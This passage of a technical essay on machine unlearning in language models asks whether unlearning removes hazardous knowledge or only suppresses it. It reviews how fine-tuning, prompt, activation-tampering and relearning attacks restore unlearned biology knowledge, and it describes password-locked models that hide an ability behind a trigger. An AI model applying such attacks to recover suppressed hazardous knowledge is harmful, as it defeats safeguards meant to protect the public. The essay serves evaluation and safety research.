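*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports a more extreme case. After an edit to suppress a memorised secret, fifty steps of training on other material left the secret's probability below 0.3%. But a probe for the memorised secret still scored a perfect 1.000, and training on the secret itself brought it back within one to three steps, depending on which part of the model the edit had changed. Together, the probe and retraining results make complete removal unlikely, even though the argument above implies it. Neither result is conclusive alone, since training on a secret also teaches it, and a probe may detect that a model memorised something without revealing what.

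A simple mechanism can make recovery incomplete even when no knowledge was removed. Many networks use units that output zero unless their input exceeds a threshold. Suppose the input carries a signal between 0 and 1, and unlearning raises the threshold to 1.2. The output is then always zero. If an attack lowers the threshold to 0.5, signal values above 0.5 produce an output again but lower values still do not, although the whole signal was present throughout. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) demonstrated a similar effect in a small network, where restoring one threshold partly exposed a suppressed feature. The same repair could fail when the internal representation had also been free to change. The paper does not claim that language models work this way.

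Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their attack would fail if a method hid each fact separately, because restoring some facts would not help restore the others. Kodama and colleagues found evidence that recovery depends on what facts have in common. In their small networks, training on unrelated statements brought back an erased concept. They measured how much of the weight change during this training lay along the direction of the original edit, and the results suggested that the training was reversing the edit through features the concept shared with other statements. If a method left no such shared features, the same attack might recover nothing, even if the concept were still there.

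An evaluator can partly correct for weak attacks. If an attack restores a share s of whatever remains, then f = s × R, and

R = f / s.

In Deeb and Roger's frozen-layer test, where the facts were certainly still present, the attack recovered about 79% of them after correcting for chance, so s was about 79%. If the same attack restored 60% of the knowledge in another model, R would be 60/79, or about 76%, and unlearning would have removed about 24% of the knowledge rather than 40%. This correction works only if both models hide their facts in a similar way. If a model hides each fact separately, s could be close to zero and the correction would be useless.

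### What several failed attacks add

Suppose an evaluator considers removal and suppression equally likely, and an attack fails on suppressed knowledge one time in five. If the attack fails, the probability of removal rises to 1/(1 + 0.2), or 83%. If a second, independent attack with the same error rate also fails, it rises to 1/(1 + 0.04), or 96%. But if the second attack fails whenever the first does, the probability stays at 83%. The value of trying many attacks therefore depends on how closely their results are related.

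Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology and saved eight versions from each training run. With one version released by other researchers, they had 65 unlearned models. They tested each with 11 attacks, of which five added text to the prompt and six tampered with the model by changing its activations or weights.

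The table shows the best version from five of the methods. ELM trains a model to imitate someone who doesn't know the subject, and TAR trains it to withstand a simulated fine-tuning attack. The writing score comes from a test of long answers and runs from 0 to 1.

| Version | Biology, no attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | General knowledge | Writing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
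| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% | 0.68 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 59% | 0.76 |
| Circuit Breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% | 0.76 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 52% | 0.13 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% | 0.12 |

On the Circuit Breaking model, the prompt attacks recovered about 5% of the gap, while tampering recovered about 91%. An evaluator who used only the prompt attacks might conclude that unlearning had removed 95% of the knowledge.

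Che and colleagues then applied principal component analysis to a table of the accuracy each attack restored in each model, giving more weight to models with better unlearning. Three components accounted for 89% of the variation. They take this as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms. It also makes 11 failed attacks much weaker evidence that knowledge was removed than 11 independent failures would be.

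The prompt attacks overlapped most, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 between their success rates, so an evaluator learns little from trying a fifth prompt attack after four have failed. The tampering attacks overlapped less. When Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict the success of the best prompt attack, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks.

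In tests by Che's team, fine-tuning usually recovered at least as much knowledge as other attacks, but not always. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of 65 models. It matched or beat a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, on 60. Feng and colleagues cite this work for roughly the claim that fine-tuning always recovers at least as much as any other attack, which would simplify testing but is slightly stronger than the results support. The 65 models are also far from independent, since most are successive versions from the same eight training runs.

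Fine-tuning can also recover less than attacks that Che and colleagues didn't include. None of their 11 attacks cancels a fixed direction in the activations, but doing so restored nearly everything in a model that had fully resisted fine-tuning on five texts. Even if fine-tuning always recovered more than every other known attack, the weights could still contain knowledge that it doesn't recover.

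Success on one test may not carry over to another either. The team found a correlation of only 0.64 between results on WMDP and on a separate biology evaluation from the Institute. After they allowed for that relationship, most of the tampering attacks' results on WMDP did little to predict how a model would do on the other test.

### When damage looks like removal

A model can also show little recovery because unlearning damaged its general ability to answer, or because unlearning barely affected it. In Ataee and Triantafillou's relearning attack, three models whose general behaviour had collapsed regained at most 1.2 percentage points on the forgotten questions. Three others changed by less than 0.6 points because they could still answer those questions after unlearning.

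Dividing by the lost accuracy only partly separates these cases. It identifies the models that lost nothing, since they have no gap to recover, but a collapsed model still looks as if unlearning had removed all of its knowledge. Ataee and Triantafillou add that even a large internal change may mean that the knowledge was removed, suppressed or rerouted, or that the model now expresses it differently.

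TAR is a harder case. In Che and colleagues' experiment, the TAR model's biology score reached only 36% after the best attack. They dismiss this resistance because the model could barely write. But the gradient difference model wrote just as badly and did slightly worse on general knowledge, and its biology score still returned to 67%, so this kind of general damage can't be the whole explanation. Since TAR trains a model to resist fine-tuning, the attacks may have been too weak. Deeb and Roger note that TAR's creators found it vulnerable to fine-tuning that trains only a small number of weights.

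A fine-tuning attack can itself overwrite facts, so a fact that is missing after the attack may still have been in the weights after unlearning. Running the same attack on the base model gives a rough estimate of how much knowledge is lost this way. The estimate is rough because an unlearned model may lose knowledge more easily than the base model.

### Half the facts, or every fact at half strength

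Even if we measured f perfectly, we would not know what the missing fraction consists of. Two unlearned models that once knew the same 100 facts could both score 50% for different reasons. The first might have completely lost 50 facts and kept the rest intact. The second might have kept all 100, but after any given attack it produces each one only half the time and otherwise gives one of many different wrong answers.

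By Deeb and Roger's definition, only the first model has lost any information. If asked the same question many times, the second model would give the right answer far more often than any other, so every fact can still be recovered from its weights.

An evaluator could tell the models apart by running two independent attacks and comparing the results question by question. In the first model, both attacks restore the same 50 facts. In the second, each attack restores its own random half, so on average only 25 facts are restored by both. The table adds a third model, in which an attack has a 90% chance of restoring each fact in one half and a 10% chance of restoring each fact in the other.

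| Model | Both attacks restore | Only one restores | Neither restores | Restored at least once in 20 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the facts lost | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Every fact at half strength | 25 | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| Half strong, half weak | 41 | 18 | 41 | 94 |

The third model shows why agreement is weak evidence of removal. Two attacks agree about 82 of its 100 facts, so an evaluator might attribute the other 18 to noise and conclude that about half the facts were gone, when all 100 are still there. This pattern is realistic, since a model probably holds a fact more firmly if it appeared often in the training text. Only many more independent attacks would reveal the weakly held facts. Four prompt attacks as closely related as those in Che and colleagues' experiment could all miss the same ones.

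Disagreement between attacks is more informative, because if one attack restores a fact that another misses, the fact was still in the weights, provided the evaluator has ruled out guessing and new learning. Attacks with equal totals, such as the two on ILU-RMU, may still restore different facts.

In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, six privacy tests and the probability of the right answer were hardly better than the accessibility score at predicting which facts would return, and none had an AUROC above 0.58. If unlearning had deleted some facts and left others intact, we might expect at least one of these measures to separate them. *Measure, Don't Optimize* suggests that unlearning disables a shared route to the facts, and that which ones return depends mostly on how the attack reopens it. This is indirect evidence that real language models are closer to the second model, although the measures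 may be too crude to detect a missing fact.

### Information that nobody can use

A developer could use a 256-bit key to encrypt the part of a model that holds its hazardous knowledge, then destroy the key. The rest of the model would work normally. Every recovery attack would fail, so f would be zero and, by the argument at the start of this section, the developer would have removed all the hazardous knowledge.

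Yet nearly all of the information is still there. Only one of the roughly 10⁷⁷ possible keys would turn the encrypted numbers back into working weights, so someone with unlimited computing power could try them all and recognise the right one. A computer testing a billion billion keys per second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to do this. Under Deeb and Roger's definition, the encryption is still not removal, because the definition sets no limit on the effort used to read the weights. Encryption would count as removal if the developer used a random key as long as the weights, and used it only once, because the encrypted numbers would then reveal nothing even to someone with unlimited computing power.

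The example shows the difference between information and usable information, which is what an attacker with a given amount of data, computation and skill can extract. A recovery experiment measures usable information for one particular attacker. A low result may be enough for a developer, but it doesn't show that the information is gone.

For practical purposes, the encrypted model is as safe as one that never had the knowledge, as long as nobody kept a copy of the key. Ordinary unlearning offers no such assurance. Decades of attempts to break good ciphers have failed, but no comparable evidence shows that the effects of RMU or NPO are hard to reverse, and a few steps of fine-tuning often reverse them. An unlearned model might be more like a password-locked model, which researchers train to show an ability only when the prompt contains a certain password. Anyone who knows the password can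 use the ability without an attack, and an evaluator who doesn't know it could mistake the locked ability for a missing one.

### Whether removal is the right target

Deeb and Roger argue that developers should aim to remove knowledge because they can't test resistance to attacks that nobody has invented yet. They accept that safety doesn't strictly require removal, since a model could in principle resist every jailbreak and still contain the knowledge. But they argue that evaluators tend to overestimate such resistance. For example, RMU withstood many automated attacks but then failed against prompts that people wrote by hand.

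Removal is no easier to verify, because it too is a claim about every possible attack, but an evaluator who can change the weights has a large advantage over one who can only write prompts. In Che and colleagues' experiments, the prompt attacks that used gradients to search for a string took between 2,560 and 25,600 forward passes through the model. They report at most 16 passes for fine-tuning, although their list of settings includes runs of 50 steps. They compare testing a model by changing its weights to designing a building for several times its expected load. If a model withstands attacks much stronger than any its users could carry out, that is some reason to expect it to withstand unfamiliar weaker ones.

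Others would set the target by how many resources an attacker needs. Misuse only has to take more than the attacker has, or more than learning the same thing elsewhere would take. If recovery is hard enough, as with the encrypted model, that can be as good as removal. This view also fits the evidence better, because experiments can measure how much data and computation a known attack takes, but not what an unknown one would find.

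Unlearning can aim to make knowledge hard to recover, but recovery can become easier later. A developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights, so its protection has to last against every later attack. Once one skilled person has restored the knowledge and shared the result, nobody else has to repeat the work. Current methods do badly even by this standard. For six of the eight methods Che and colleagues tested, a single training step on 64 texts about non-hazardous biology raised accuracy on questions about the unlearned material by more than 25 percentage points.

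Making knowledge hard to recover is most convincing as a goal when people can use the model only through a company's servers. The company can refuse to fine-tune the model on suspicious data, limit repeated attempts and withdraw the model if someone finds a new attack. For published weights, removing the knowledge seems the better goal, even though nobody can fully verify its removal.

Feng and colleagues take a third position, that current tests are inconclusive because attacks can add information and results change with the answer format. This is a fair criticism of many tests, but it is weaker against those that show suppression. When training on school arithmetic restores most of a model's lost virology, the attack can't have supplied the answers, so it is safe to conclude that the restored knowledge was suppressed rather than removed. Removal is much harder to establish, because a failed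 attack always has several possible explanations.

Some of the disagreement comes from developers not saying what they are trying to achieve. Deeb and Roger recommend that anyone who proposes an unlearning method state whether it is meant to remove information or to make it harder to access. A recovery of 40% would count against a claim of complete removal, but might be acceptable for a method meant only to make the information harder to access.

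### What would favour partial removal

Partial removal and strong suppression can both put a ceiling on recovery, but further attacks should give different results in the two cases. If the missing facts are gone, different kinds of attack should keep failing on the same facts, and combining the attacks should not help. If the facts are only suppressed, some of them should return when the attack changes or uses more data.

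The evaluator can test this more directly by teaching the missing facts again. Suppose no attack has recovered 40 facts. The evaluator mixes them with 40 invented facts of the same kind and difficulty, trains the model on all 80, and counts how many repetitions each group needs. If the invented facts take 12 repetitions and the missing ones take 4, the savings are 67%, and something of the missing facts must have survived. If both groups take 12, removal becomes much more plausible. The evaluator should run the same comparison on a model that was never taught the missing facts, in case they are easier to learn for some other reason. An unlearning method that slows later training could also hide the savings.

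The model must also keep its general ability, or damage remains an obvious explanation for the incomplete recovery. It would help to show that the attack can recover the facts from a model that certainly contains them and hides them in a similar way, as Deeb and Roger did with frozen layers. Finally, there should be some reason to expect the unlearning method to destroy information, as there is when a developer distils an unlearned model into a randomly initialized one.

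Measurements inside the model can add evidence that knowledge was removed, if the developer hasn't trained against them. *Measure, Don't Optimize* compared models by their Unlearning Depth Score, which copies activations between models to estimate how thoroughly unlearning removed the facts. The paper also tried to recover the facts by training each model on some of TOFU's forgotten authors and testing it on others. The table shows how many answers this attack recovered.

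| Version | Depth score | General usefulness | Answers restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, shallow | 0.34 | 0.44 | 80.0% |
| Gradient difference, deep | 0.97 | 0.56 | 2.5% |
| RMU, shallow | 0.17 | – | 69.5% |
| RMU, deep | 0.99 | – | 0.0% |
| IdkDPO, which trains "I don't know" replies | 0.81 | 0.57 | 2.0% |
| Trained to lower the accessibility score | 0.76 | 0.47 | 38.7% |

The gradient difference result is quite good evidence of removal. The deep version was more useful than the shallow one, so general damage doesn't explain why so little knowledge came back. The RMU comparison is weaker evidence. It has no figures for usefulness, so general damage to the deep version could explain the result.

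The last two rows show the limits of the depth score. Their scores differ by only 0.05, but the attack restored about 19 times as many answers in one as in the other. The model in the last row also shows that training against an internal measure can lower the score while leaving more answers recoverable. Without the penalty on accessibility, the same method had an accessibility score of 0.67, and the attack restored 28.3% of the answers. With the strongest penalty, the score fell to 0.55, but the attack restored 38.7%.

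All of these models learned about TOFU's fictitious authors through fine-tuning, and knowledge learned that way seems unusually easy to remove. The case for partial removal would be stronger if someone found the same contrast between deep and shallow unlearning for facts from a model's original training.
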